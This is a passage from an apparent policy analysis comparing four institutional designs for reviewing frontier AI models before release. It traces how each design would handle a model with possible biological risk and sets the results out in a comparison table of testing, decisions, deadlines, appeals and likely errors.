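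The committee of equals is the design most likely to hold back a safe model. Energy can insist on the study without losing anything, while the company loses at least two weeks of sales to its rival. The delay also provides less protection after day 21 if it turns out that people can learn the same biological step from the rival's model. A majority vote would let the company launch on time, but most members know little biology and might outvote the department that understands it.

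When the testers have no power, nobody has to resolve the dispute before launch. A careful company might add the filter anyway, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's hacking functions without an order, but a company worried about its rival might not. Under OpenAI's blueprint, it could launch before the study was finished. The most likely error is to release a dangerous model and then restrict it abruptly, perhaps after a competitor reports a problem that CAISI had already described on day 12.

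What happens on day 35 depends on the rules governing the emergency official. Under Anthropic's bill, a study showing that amateurs do better with the model might not be enough to convince a judge that a deadly attack was imminent. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act without first persuading a judge, but would still have to find that a catastrophic risk was imminent. In all four designs, officials can still correct a mistake on day 35 because the company hosts the model. If the company had published the weights on day 21, officials could not recall them once the study appeared.

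| | Single regulator | Lead agency with advisers | Committee of equals | Testers and a separate emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Regulator, or private bodies it licenses | A central evaluator and specialist agencies | Members, or an evaluator they share | A government office or private evaluators |
| Who decides | Regulator | Lead agency, then senior officials, then the president | Members together; the president if they can't agree | Company, unless the emergency official intervenes |
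| Time limit | One limit for the whole review | A separate limit for each step | One limit, which refiling restarts | A limit on testing; an emergency order can come at any time |
| If time runs out | Release or refusal, as the law provides | A silent adviser consents; a late lead agency leaves the case open | The case waits | Release |
| Appeal | Company goes to court | Departments appeal upwards; company goes to court | Company can usually challenge only the procedure | Company goes to court, usually after the order takes effect |
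| What outsiders could see | The decision and its reasons | Also each department's written position, if published | Yearly totals, as with CFIUS | Test reports, if published; any emergency order |
| Where it stalls | Incomplete files; backlogs | Lead agency; meetings of senior officials | Any member that holds out | Rarely before release; afterwards, in proving an emergency |
| Likeliest error in the example | Releasing a biologically dangerous model on the advice it prefers | Releasing one after specialists miss a deadline or lose a vote | Holding back a safe model | Releasing a dangerous model, then restricting it abruptly |
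| Nearest examples | MONITOR and SAFE Acts; EU AI Office, mostly after release | Export licensing; loosely, China's registration | CFIUS | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's bill; OpenAI's blueprint, without the emergency power; American practice in June 2026 |
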